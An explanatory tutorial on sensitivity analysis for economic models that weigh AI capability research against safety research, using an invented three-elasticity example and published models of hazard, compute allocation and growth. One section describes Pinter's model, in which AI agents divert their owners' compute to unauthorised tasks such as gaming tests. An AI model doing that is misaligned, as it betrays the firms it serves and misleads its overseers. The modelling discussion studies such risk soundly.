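# Finding which assumed elasticity drives the result in a model of AI capability and safety trade-offs

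## The task, its terms, and an example model

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's result. Engineers, environmental scientists and economists all use it. It is important for a new group of economic models that relate the computing power, money and staff used for AI development and AI safety to the risk of a catastrophe. Economists use these models to ask, for instance, whether a laboratory that moves chips from capability research to safety research lowers the danger or mostly prolongs a dangerous period.

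The answers depend on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. If the elasticity of research pace with respect to computing power ("compute") is 0.5, then one percent more compute raises the pace by about half a percent, since 1.01^0.5 ≈ 1.005. Economists can estimate some elasticities from data. But nobody has measured how the risk of losing control of AI responds to safety spending, because no such loss of control has happened, so modellers assume a value.

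In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the share of GDP that a society should spend on reducing this risk. He multiplies three numbers: an elasticity of extinction risk with respect to spending of 0.01, an extinction risk of 1 percent, and a remaining life worth about 180 times a year's consumption. The result is about 1.8 percent of GDP. The figure of 180 comes from dividing the $10 million value that American policymakers commonly place on a life by annual consumption of $56,000 per person. Jones can point to a survey of AI researchers for the risk, with median answers of 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording, but he says only that his value for the elasticity seems plausible.

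A 10 percent error in any of the three inputs changes the product by 10 percent, so which input drives the result depends on how wrong each might be. The elasticity might be off by a factor of ten, though the official value of a life probably isn't. If the elasticity were 0.001, the recommended spending would drop to about 0.18 percent of GDP.

That is a small example of the analyst's task, which is to find which guess drives the result in a model where some of the elasticities are guesses. When the model only multiplies three factors, the analyst can learn much of this by inspection. But most of the models in question have more parameters, and the parameters do not simply multiply.

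### The terms

The percentage rule breaks down for large changes, so modellers raise the quantity to a power instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes the pace of capability research proportional to compute raised to a power, which he sets to one half in his calculations. Halving the compute then cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71 percent, whereas the percentage rule would give 75 percent. The power is the elasticity, and keeping it the same however much compute the lab has is also an assumption. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explicitly assumes that the two central elasticities in his model are constant. One consequence in his model is that AI never automates all of AI research, however far the technology advances.

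A composed model is made of sub-models, each with its own parameters, and feeds the result of one into the next. In Gan's model, for example, the share of compute used for capability research sets the pace of that research, and the pace sets the date at which each level of capability arrives. A later date leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate. Capability, pace and knowledge together determine the hazard, the monthly probability of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a related paper, divides a very similar model into four blocks: compute and capability, safety knowledge, hazard, and services to customers.

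In a chain like this, an error in an elasticity near the start passes through every later link, and the later links determine how much it affects the result. If extra months carried no danger and taught nobody anything, the elasticity of research pace could be badly wrong and the hazard would hardly change. Some links are also better supported than others. Gan's table gives a source for each baseline number. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and so reflect its judgment. Others, such as a tenfold rise in research speed over the period, are marked only "Assumed". Gan writes that the baseline numbers "are not estimates".

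The output is the single number or yes-or-no answer whose sensitivity the analyst examines. A model can have several outputs, and they may depend on different inputs. Gan computes both a probability of catastrophe and a funding threshold, the point at which it becomes cheaper to take safety compute from customers than from capability research. When he lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the probability under his front-loaded safety policy falls from 51 to 14 percent, but the funding threshold does not change. Whether the assumed level of risk matters therefore depends on which output the analyst examines.

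A baseline is the set of central parameter values from which variations start. A prior is the probability distribution that the modeller assigns to a parameter before running the model. In Jones's model, for example, the fraction of avoidable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate has a baseline value of 0.5 and a uniform prior from 0 to 0.99, so every value in that range is equally likely. Priors are independent when the modeller draws each parameter separately, so that a high value of one gives no information about another. Local methods, which examine the model around one chosen point, can do without priors. Methods that cover the whole range of the inputs generally need them (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025, *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*).

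A model's baseline and its priors can give different answers even when the same person chose both. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with no growth in compute or in the number of researchers. His model requires two ratios to exceed one. At the baseline they are 1.07 and 3.45, so the answer is yes, but the full model supports that answer less firmly than the baseline alone suggests. When he draws 200,000 random sets of his six inputs from their priors, both ratios exceed one in only 49 percent of the draws, and the median of the smaller ratio is 0.99.

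In uncertainty analysis, the analyst runs the model many times with different input values and describes the spread of results. Tadepalli's 49 percent and his interval of 0.44 to 2.21 for the smaller ratio are results of this kind.

Sensitivity analysis identifies which input contributes most to the uncertainty in a model's output. In Tadepalli's model, that input is the rate at which AI systems become more efficient in their use of compute. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in his yes-or-no output, against 24 percent for the other five inputs together. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, argue that modellers should estimate the output's uncertainty first, since they can't apportion it among the inputs until they have. They also warn that economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean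 a check on whether a result holds under other modelling choices, a usage they trace to an influential paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer. A section with that title in an economics paper may therefore not identify which input matters most.

Parameter calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model reproduces chosen targets, which may come from data or from judgment. Gan sets the productivity of safety research at 0.086116 per month because, at that value, a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's example, but Gan chose to treat the 40 percent as the effect of such a pause. The five significant figures therefore reflect how closely the model matches a judgment. Jones uses the word even more loosely, since he "calibrates" partly by picking ranges that look reasonable.

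Probability calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Checking this requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which cannot exist for a catastrophe that would happen at most once. A model can therefore match all its targets exactly even though nobody has checked its probabilities.

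### An invented example

The model below is small enough to work by hand, which makes the methods easier to compare. Both the model and its numbers are invented and do not describe any actual laboratory, so the results are not findings about AI.

A lab divides a fixed amount of compute between capability research and safety research. It raises the safety share from 10 to 40 percent, which cuts the capability share from 90 to 60 percent. The model's output is the change in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over development until the lab reaches a fixed level of capability. Three elasticities connect the decision to the output.

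| Elasticity | What it connects | Prior | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_C | capability compute to research pace | uniform, 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 |
| e_T | length of development to cumulative hazard | uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| e_S | safety compute to cumulative hazard (a higher value means more protection) | uniform, 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

The priors are independent, and the three means form the baseline.

Each link has a counterpart in the literature. Research pace scales with capability compute to the power e_C, as in Gan, who sets the exponent at one half, a little below the mean used here. Cumulative hazard scales with the length of development to the power e_T. This exponent is 1 if all the danger comes from time, because each month with a powerful system is another chance for something to go wrong, and 0 if all of it comes from the steps up in capability, whatever their speed. Gan assigns half of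 his reference hazard to each source, which corresponds to an e_T of 0.5 for small changes with safety knowledge held fixed.

Cumulative hazard also scales with safety compute to the power minus e_S. This form has a precedent in Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), where the hazard rises with total consumption raised to one power and falls with total safety spending raised to another. If society devotes a fixed share of its workers and scientists to safety, the hazard falls toward zero when the safety power is larger and grows without limit when the consumption power is larger. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 0.4 for consumption and 0.3 for safety, but he says the exercise is "not meant to be a formal calibration". He looked for good data on safety spending and found none.

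His 0.3 and Jones's 0.01 both fall within the prior for e_S. The two numbers concern different kinds of spending and different risks, so they are not bounds on a single true value. But they show how much two economists' figures can differ when no measurement constrains them.

The derivation takes four steps. Capability compute falls to two thirds of its old level, so the pace falls to (2/3)^e_C of its old value. Development has the same distance to cover at that slower pace, so its length grows by the factor (3/2)^e_C. The extra length multiplies cumulative hazard by (3/2)^(e_C·e_T). Safety compute meanwhile quadruples, which multiplies cumulative hazard by 4^(−e_S). Natural logarithms turn the product of the last two factors into a sum, and since ln(3/2) = 0.405 and ln 4 = 1.386, the log change in hazard is

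L = 0.405·e_C·e_T − 1.386·e_S.

The shift towards safety lowers the hazard if L is negative and raises it if L is positive. The left-hand term is the increase in hazard from going slowly, and the right-hand term is the reduction from the additional safety compute. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the 2019 paper, describes a similar drawback to going slowly. It argues that once some risky technology exists, standing still is no longer safe, and faster development can lower the risk indirectly.

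At the baseline, the pace falls to 78 percent of its old value, so a 20-month project takes about 25.5 months. The longer exposure raises cumulative hazard by 13 percent, and the safety compute multiplies it by 0.76. Together, these effects give L = 0.405 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 1.386 × 0.2, or about −0.156. Since e^(−0.156) is 0.856, cumulative hazard falls by about 14 percent. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is cumulative hazard, so it falls by less. A lab that started at Gan's 75 percent would end up just under 70 percent.

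The model omits a lot, including growth in compute. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a lab that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months late; without that growth, it would finish 7.5 months late. The model also omits the extra time to learn about safety that slower development gives a lab in Gan's model. These omissions would make the example unsuitable as a guide to policy, but they keep the equation simple enough for anyone to check with a pocket calculator.

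Moving the elasticities away from their baseline values changes the size of the result and sometimes its sign. With e_S at 0.3, e_C at 0.4 and e_T at 0.3, hazard falls by 31 percent. With e_S at 0.1 and both of the others at 0.9, it rises by 21 percent. Across the range of the priors, the result varies from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 50 percent. The largest fall occurs when safety compute is at its most protective and time has no effect on hazard. The largest rise occurs when safety compute has no effect, pace is proportional to compute, and hazard is proportional to time.

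The share of draws in which hazard rises can be calculated without simulation. L is positive when e_S is less than (0.405/1.386)·e_C·e_T, or about 0.2925·e_C·e_T. Because e_S is uniform from 0 to 0.4, this happens in a fraction 0.2925·e_C·e_T/0.4 of the draws for any given e_C and e_T. Since e_C and e_T are independent, their product averages 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which gives an overall fraction of 0.219. So the lab's decision increases the hazard it was supposed to reduce in about 22 percent of draws. Because the priors are invented, this figure does not estimate a probability for any real lab.

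The central result is that hazard falls by 14 percent, but it rises in more than a fifth of the draws. The task is to find which of the three elasticities drives this result, and the equation gives reasons to suspect more than one. The multiplier on e_S is over three times the other multiplier, because safety compute quadruples while capability compute shrinks by only a third. But if e_T were zero, hazard could not rise in any draw, however little the safety compute achieved. The elasticity e_C matters only to the extent that time is dangerous.

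## Choosing the output and the range for each elasticity

Before running the model, the analyst picks an output, decides which quantities to treat as parameters, and gives each one a range. The ranking of the elasticities depends heavily on these choices, so another analyst who chose differently could name a different driver from the same equations.

### The output

In the example model, the length of the project depends only on e_C, so the other two elasticities don't affect how late the lab will finish, however uncertain they are. If the lab's managers instead want to know how cumulative hazard changes, e_S matters most.

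The level of risk also depends on the hazard before the shift, and more strongly than it depends on e_S. With the elasticities at their baseline, a starting probability of catastrophe between Gan's 25 and 75 percent gives a final probability between 22 and 69 percent. If the lab starts at 75 percent, moving e_S through its whole range changes the final probability only from 79 to 59 percent. The starting hazard does not affect which policy is better, because it multiplies the cumulative hazard of every policy by the same factor.

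A yes-or-no output can also fail to show which of two policies is better. The lab could raise its safety share to 20 percent instead of 40. The larger shift increases hazard in about 22 percent of draws, but the smaller shift is better in about 31 percent. In the 9 percent that make up the difference, the larger shift reduces hazard, but by less than the smaller one would. An analyst who only checks whether the larger shift raises hazard will count those draws as successes.

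Turning a number into a yes-or-no answer also changes each elasticity's share of the variance. Learning e_S exactly would remove about 77 percent of the variance in the log change in hazard, but only about 48 percent of the variance in whether hazard rises. Another 38 percent or so of the variance in whether hazard rises comes from interactions between elasticities.

For example, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from the owners' work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. More diversion raises the probability of a common loss, which destroys part of every firm's output. The risk of this loss makes honest work less rewarding for the agents, so diversion can lead to more diversion, and the model may have several equilibria, some with little diversion and some with a lot.

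The amount of diversion in this model follows almost directly from one input, the share that agents would divert if there were no common risk. When that input is 2 percent, the model gives about 2.01 percent in one typical case. The number of equilibria depends instead on how likely and how severe the common loss is, and on the scale of the agents' reward for the unauthorised task, which Pinter assumed. Holding diversion without common risk at 2 percent, he finds combinations with three equilibria when that scale is 0.1, but no such combinations when it is 1. An analyst who looked only at the amount of diversion might never examine the reward scale.

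### Combinations that data can identify

Data sometimes determine the ratio or product of two elasticities but not either elasticity individually. The analyst should then vary that ratio or product, because varying the two elasticities separately produces cases that the data already rule out.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard model of research in which the growth rate of productivity, A, is proportional to A^(−φ)·I^λ, where I is the input to research. The exponent λ measures how strongly research responds to more input, and φ measures how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. If AI can replace human labour, growth keeps accelerating when λ/φ + β exceeds 1, where β is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. The paper uses an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the US economy, so growth keeps accelerating for any β above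 0.68.

The condition depends only on the ratio of λ to φ, which long-run data can supply. When productivity grows at a steady rate, the drag from φ must offset the push from λ, so φ times the growth rate of productivity equals λ times the growth rate of research input. If research input grows by 3 percent a year and productivity by 0.96 percent, the ratio is 0.32. These growth rates don't determine λ and φ separately, since λ could be 0.32 with φ at 1, or 0.16 with φ at 0.5.

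When an analyst varies λ alone or φ alone, most of the large apparent effect on whether growth accelerates comes from ratios that the evidence doesn't support. The separate values still matter for timing. Doubling research input immediately raises the growth rate by 25 percent if λ is 0.32, but by only 12 percent if λ is 0.16, although technology ends up 25 percent ahead in both cases. If the output includes a date, the analyst can treat the ratio and φ as the two parameters and give each its own range.

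*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth by the research institute Epoch AI, shows how a model can end up using a different ratio from the one that was estimated. Epoch AI writes that the most reliable estimates usually apply to λ/φ, and for computer hardware it cites an estimate of 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1). It sets λ to 0.4 and divides by 5.2 to get φ = 0.077. Since λ in the model measures the response to money rather than to researchers, Epoch AI then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, which lowers λ to 0.14 and the ratio to 1.8. The same conversion turns the estimated range into about 1.5 to 2.5.

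However, the model's users can set λ from 0.0625 to 1 and φ from 0.01 to 1. Drawing the two independently from these ranges can give a ratio λ/φ as low as 0.06 or as high as 100. A sensitivity analysis on those draws would mostly show the effect of discarding the best-supported number.

The example model also contains a combination of this kind, since the elasticities e_C and e_T enter the equation only as a product. If researchers could observe capability compute and cumulative hazard but not the length of projects, they could estimate only the product. Writing such a product as two parameters can lower its place in the ranking. Treated as one parameter, it accounts for about 23 percent of the variance in the log change in hazard. Splitting it gives e_T about 15 percent and e_C about 7 percent, with the rest in their interaction.

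### The width of the ranges

Suppose a more confident modeller narrows the range of e_S from 0–0.4 to 0.15–0.25 but keeps the same mean. The table shows the share of the variance in the log change in hazard that each elasticity contributes by itself, calculated from the variances of the three priors.

| Prior for e_S | e_S | e_T | e_C | Interaction of e_C and e_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 77% | 15% | 7% | 2% |
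| 0.15 to 0.25 | 17% | 52% | 23% | 8% |

Narrowing the prior, with nothing else changed, moves the parameter that had contributed most of the variance to third place and puts e_T first. The baseline result is still a 14 percent fall in hazard. But the share of draws in which hazard rises drops from 22 percent to about 8 percent, so the narrower prior also makes the policy look safer.

The effect is large because variance grows with the square of the width. Making the range for e_S one quarter as wide cuts its variance to one sixteenth. The contributions of the other two elasticities don't change, so their shares rise only because the total is smaller.

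With the mean at 0.2, e_S and e_T contribute equally when the range for e_S is about 0.18 wide, or roughly 0.11 to 0.29. It is useful to report this interval next to the ranking, because readers can then disagree about the range without disputing the model. The main driver is e_S if a reader thinks it could plausibly lie outside the interval, and e_T if they are confident that e_S lies well inside it.

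Many analysts avoid choosing a prior by moving every parameter up and down by the same percentage, often 20 percent. The alternative is to give each parameter a range with the same probability, such as the middle 80 percent of its prior. The next table shows how far the log change in hazard moves when one elasticity goes from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at baseline.

| Range | e_S | e_T | e_C |
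|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline plus or minus 20% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle 80% of the original priors | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Middle 80%, with e_S narrowed to 0.15–0.25 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The 20 percent rule ranks e_T and e_C equally, because the same percentage change in either factor has the same effect on their product. It doesn't account for e_T being anywhere from 0 to 1 while e_C is at least 0.2. It also ranks e_S first whichever prior the modeller holds. For the confident modeller, 20 percent either way happens to match the middle 80 percent of the prior for e_S, 0.16 to 0.24. But for e_T the rule covers only 0.4 to 0.6, while the middle 80 percent of the prior runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

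Changing each parameter by the same percentage shows how strongly the equations respond to a small proportional error, which can help in finding mistakes in the code or understanding the mechanism. It doesn't identify which uncertainty matters most, because it assumes that the analyst knows every parameter equally well.

The 20 percent rule also produces different ranges depending on the units. *GATE* includes the computation needed to train an AI system that can automate every task, with a default of 10^36.5 arithmetic operations and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Adding 20 percent to the number of operations is a tiny change relative to that range, but adding 20 percent to the exponent gives almost 10^44, far above the top of the range. The rule also produces no variation for a parameter whose default is zero, such as the role of land and other natural resources in the same model.

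A modeller may not have set every published range on the same basis, so the ranges need checking before anyone uses them to compare parameters. In GATE, the time it takes to turn investment into ordinary capital ranges from half a year to two years, a factor of two on either side of the default. Epoch AI chose this range even though it cites a study whose estimates of the parameter run from roughly 0.1 to 10. For φ in hardware research, it allows about a factor of ten on either side. If an analyst varies both parameters across these ranges, part of the difference in their effects will come from Epoch AI having set one range more cautiously than the other.

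Epoch AI considers three inputs highly uncertain: the training compute needed for automation, the cost of expanding the stock of compute quickly, and the gap between society's return on research and the investor's. It sets the exponent for the cost of expansion at 4, with a range of 3 to 5, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, because it expects chip production to be much harder to scale up. It also warns that varying the parameters cannot fully deal with simplifications in the model's structure, such as leaving out the limits imposed by scarce training data. A wide range for the training requirement may capture some of the uncertainty about data.

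### Where the numbers come from

The justification for a range's width depends on where the elasticity came from. An estimate from data has a standard error, but that error is calculated on the assumption that the equation behind the estimate is correct. The elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labour shows how much this assumption can matter.

An elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits production. If compute and research labour are strong complements, AI systems that do researchers' work will speed up progress only until they run short of compute for experiments.

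Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from panel data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with the last two covered for only the final few years. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the regression measures how far firms shifted their mix towards compute in response. Because the firms do not publish all the necessary figures, Whitfill and Wu inferred research compute from training compute, using a ratio reported only for OpenAI, and filled gaps in the wage data from sources such as job postings.

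With compute itself as the input, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative value, so they treated it as roughly zero, which makes the two inputs near-perfect complements.

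After allowing for the guesswork in the data, the standard errors were 0.68 and 0.30. The two-standard-error interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.9 for the first version and stays below about 0.5 for the second, so the two do not overlap. An analyst who builds a prior from either regression will get a fairly narrow range, and whether compute stops the acceleration will depend on which regression they chose. A single range from 0 to 4 would better reflect the disagreement, but it would put much of its weight on values around 1, which neither regression supports. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity more directly.

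Modellers can also leave such a parameter out. Tadepalli writes that his model does not describe how a shortage of compute for experiments or training could prevent an intelligence explosion. He includes substitution between research tasks, but restricts that elasticity to values between 0 and 1. Omitting a bottleneck from a model in effect fixes its strength at a single value, so no sensitivity analysis of that model can rank it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds compute for experiments, compute for running AI systems, and data to its baseline model. It treats shortages of these inputs as possible reasons for a lower value of its central elasticity, the response of algorithmic progress to AI capabilities.

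Many elasticities come from another field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) needs the elasticity of research effort with respect to cognitive labour, most of which AI might one day supply. It uses 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. This reasoning holds if research follows a Cobb–Douglas equation, in which the share of spending that a cost-minimising firm devotes to each input equals that input's elasticity. The paper acknowledges that cognitive labour is not the same as human labour, but gives no clear reason to lower the figure, since AI could take over some work that now counts as non-labour spending.

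A Cobb–Douglas equation also fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. If the true value is closer to either of Whitfill and Wu's results, 0.7 is accurate at best for the present. As AI multiplies the supply of cognitive labour, labour's elasticity would fall towards zero if labour and compute are complements, and rise towards 1 if they are substitutes. The uncertainty about 0.7 is therefore much larger than any error in the spending statistics.

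GATE bases its value of λ on an estimate from a more distant field, the development of the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI chose Stockfish because the data on it were by far the best. It uses the same starting value for research on chips.

Epoch AI bases its parameter for substitution between labour tasks, ρ, on estimates of the economy-wide elasticity of substitution, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity, these estimates correspond to ρ values from −1.22 to −0.15. Their midpoint is about −0.69, and Epoch AI uses −0.65. It then sets the range for ρ at −5 to −0.2, choosing the upper limit so that tasks are always complements. This range corresponds to elasticities from 0.17 to 0.83, so it extends far below the lowest of the borrowed estimates and excludes the highest.

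The missing part of the range has large effects. Epoch AI gives the example of an economy that gains unlimited labour for a third of its tasks. If ρ is −0.5, output rises to 2.25 times its old level. By the same formula, the multiple is 1.08 when ρ is −5, 7.6 when it is −0.2, and about 15 when it is −0.15. The seemingly small change of lowering the borrowed range's upper limit from −0.15 to −0.2 therefore halves the largest effect that automation can have in this example.

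When modellers have no data, even from a related field, they rely on judgment, and some now ask language models for it. Pinter asked four language models, three times each, about a hypothetical British economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. The questions were how much capacity AI agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 percent, and how much income would survive such a loss. The central answers ranged from 1 to 6.5 percent for diversion, from 0.5 to 2.5 percent for the probability of a loss, and from 80 to 90 percent for surviving income.

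All twelve sets of answers gave a single equilibrium, with agents diverting between 1 and 6.6 percent of capacity. Pinter cautions that low diversion without common risk is "largely an input to this exercise" and that the model's own feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points. He also reports that the responses differed over what counted as diversion, with some describing firms' agents manipulating tests and others describing actions that affected shared systems.

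The spread of the twelve central answers is a poor guide to the width of a prior, because it measures how far the responses differ from one another, and language models with similar training may share the same errors. The ranges stated within the responses were much wider. For the probability of a common loss, the upper percentiles ran from 8 to 30 percent, while the central answers were no more than 2.5 percent. Pinter used values within one response's stated ranges to build a case with three equilibria, in which agents divert nothing, 8.5 percent or 28 percent of capacity. No response had proposed that combination, and Pinter assigns it no probability, but an analyst who sampled only from the spread of central answers would never have found it.

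Pinter had to convert the answers on diversion into a parameter, the weight that agents place on the unauthorised task. Central answers from 1 to 6.5 percent become weights from about 0.255 to 0.283. The weights look far more certain than the answers because almost any small amount of diversion implies a weight near 0.25. Moving a baseline weight of 0.27 by 20 percent either way would make diversion without common risk range from zero to about 14 percent.

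Other values are assumed mainly because the equations can't be solved without them. Pinter did not ask the language models about the production elasticity, which relates output to useful AI work. He set it at 0.10, then varied it from 0.05 to 0.20 while also varying the reward scale from 0.03 to 1. Each of the twelve central assessments still gave a single equilibrium. This is good evidence that the assumed elasticity does not drive the number of equilibria near those assessments, though Pinter notes that larger risks combined with other reward scales can produce several.

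Trade economists have dealt with a similar problem, but they had data from which to estimate the key elasticity. They use large models of the world economy to predict the effects of free trade agreements, and critics had long complained that these models had weak statistical foundations. The results are particularly sensitive to the elasticity of substitution among imports from different countries. Hertel, Hummels and colleagues (2007), in *How confident can we be of CGE-based assessments of Free Trade Agreements?*, estimated that elasticity for a study of a proposed agreement covering the Americas. They took both the values and the errors from the same estimation, so the width of each range reflected how precisely they had estimated the elasticity.

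Hertel and colleagues could do this because countries record what they import and at what price. AI laboratories have comparable records for e_C, since they know how much compute their researchers used and can track how fast the research progressed. For e_S, an analyst can only state a range, explain its width, and show how wide it must be for e_S to rank first.

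## Varying one parameter at a time

The simplest way to get a ranking from a baseline and a set of ranges is to vary one parameter at a time. The analyst runs the model at the baseline, then sets one parameter to the low end of its range and then the high end, recording the output each time, and returns it to its baseline value before varying the next. The difference between the outputs at the two ends is that parameter's swing. A model with k parameters needs 2k + 1 runs, so the example model needs seven.

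With e_C and e_T at their baseline values, the example equation becomes L = 0.122 − 1.386·e_S. L is 0.12 when e_S is 0 and −0.43 when e_S is 0.4, a swing of 0.55. The table gives the same calculation for all three elasticities, with the outcome at each end of its range converted into a percentage change in cumulative hazard.

| Elasticity | Range | Hazard at low end | Hazard at high end | Swing in L | Value at which L = 0 |
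|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_S | 0 to 0.4 | +13% | −35% | 0.55 | 0.088 |
| e_T | 0 to 1 | −24% | −3% | 0.24 | 1.14 (outside range) |
| e_C | 0.2 to 1 | −21% | −7% | 0.16 | 1.37 (outside range) |

A tornado chart shows these results as horizontal bars on a common scale, ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its name. A vertical line marks the baseline output. It helps to draw a second vertical line where the conclusion changes. Here that line is at zero change in hazard, and only the bar for e_S crosses it.

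The last column of the table lists the switching values, which the analyst finds by setting L to zero and solving for one elasticity at a time. The lab's decision raises the hazard only if safety compute is weak, with e_S below about 0.088. The other two elasticities can't reverse the result alone, because each would have to exceed the top of its range.

A switching value doesn't depend on the parameter's own prior, so readers can compare it with their own estimate of the parameter. Jones's 0.01 is below the switching value of 0.088, and Aschenbrenner's 0.3 is above it. Either number would determine the sign of the result if it described this lab, though neither was meant to.

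About 22 percent of the prior for e_S lies below the switching value, the same as the share of draws in which hazard rises. The two figures match in this simple model because the prior for e_S is uniform and the product e_C·e_T averages exactly its baseline value, but in most models they differ.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a switching value that takes a few lines of arithmetic to calculate. A regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no capability milestone by more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If all compute goes to safety research and its productivity equals the fitted value, that takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has at most 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and can be delayed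 by 12. Since 17.2/30 is 0.57, no policy can keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is below 57 percent of the fitted value.

To keep both promises, the lab needs productivity above 0.57 of the fitted value, but that may not be enough because it also needs compute for development. The paper describes a policy that keeps both promises once productivity is 21 percent above that minimum, or about 0.69 of the fitted value. The true switching value is therefore between 0.57 and 0.69, which leaves little room for error in a quantity that nobody has measured.

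### Slopes and swings

The local derivative is the rate at which the output changes as a parameter moves slightly from its baseline. In the example model, the derivatives of L are −1.386 for e_S, 0.243 for e_T and 0.203 for e_C. L is linear in each elasticity when the other two are fixed, so each swing exactly equals the absolute value of the derivative times the width of the range.

The derivative does not depend on that width. With the confident modeller's narrower range, the swing for e_S falls to 0.14 and ranks last, but its derivative is still more than five times as large as the next one. Ranking by derivatives shows which parameter the equations are most sensitive to, while ranking by swings also accounts for how wrong each value could be.

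Even the derivative multiplied by the width of the parameter's range can mislead when the output is nonlinear in that parameter, because the slope changes away from the baseline. The published model below is strongly nonlinear.

### Who should give up compute for safety research

A lab that wants more compute for safety research has to take it from customers or capability research. Gan compares these two options by how much each reduces cumulative hazard per unit of customer services lost, measured on an index. His answer is a funding threshold, which he derives from a trade-off between two kinds of cost.

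At the baseline allocation, capability research has 50 percent of compute, safety research 14.8 percent and customers 35.2 percent. Moving one more percentage point from customers to safety removes about 0.033 of cumulative hazard and reduces services by 0.39 units, which is 0.084 of hazard removed per unit of services lost. Taking the point from capability research instead removes about 0.041, or 25 percent more, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. This removes at least as much hazard per unit of services lost as taking compute from customers if it reduces services by no more than 0.49 units.

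The delay in better AI systems reaching customers accounts for about 0.30 of those 0.49 units. The remaining 0.19 must come from the development period ending later, since capability research releases its compute only when it stops. Each point taken from research postpones that date by 0.11 months. This postponement loses 0.19 units if finishing would raise customer services by 34 percent. Since services grow with the square root of customers' compute, a 34 percent gain requires 1.34², or 1.8, times as much compute. That would raise customers' share of compute from 35.2 to 63.5 percent, which is the threshold.

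If customers will have more than 63.5 percent of compute after completion, finishing is valuable enough to them that the lab should avoid delay and take the safety compute from customers. If they will have less, the lab should take it from capability research. Gan considers two extreme cases. In full redeployment, customers can use all the freed compute at once and end up with 95 percent. In no redeployment, they can use none of it and stay at the 45 percent they had before any extra compute went to safety. The baseline threshold lies between these two shares, so the answer depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. A parameter change makes the answer the same in both cases if it moves the threshold above the full-redeployment share or below the no-redeployment share.

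The table shows what happens to the threshold when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Threshold at low value | Threshold at high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on customer services | 0.5 | 239.9% at 0.25 | 42.9% at 0.75 |
| Elasticity of research pace to compute | 0.5 | 98.2% at 0.3 | 41.1% at 1 |
| Share of compute in capability research | 50% | 46.6% at 35% | 97.4% at 65% |
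| Research speed at the end relative to the start | 10 times | 78.6% at 3 times | 53.9% at 30 times |
| Share of hazard that accrues with time | 50% | 65.3% at 25% | 61.8% at 75% |
| Length of development at full speed | 18 months | 60.6% at 9 months | 60.9% at 36 months |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 63.5% at 5% | 63.5% at 90% |

The elasticity of research pace determines how much taking compute from research delays completion. Each percentage point taken delays it by 0.08 months at an elasticity of 0.3 and, by Gan's formula, 0.15 months at an elasticity of 1. A large research share also reduces this delay, because one point is a smaller fraction of the researchers' compute. When the research share is 35 percent, customers start with 60 percent of compute rather than 45. The threshold of 46.6 percent is then below the share they would have even without redeployment,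 so the compute should come from customers.

The exponent on customer services sets how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. With a low exponent, customers who have already lost some compute suffer heavily from losing more, so it becomes better to take compute from capability research. At 0.25, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so taking compute from research is better no matter how much compute customers can use later.

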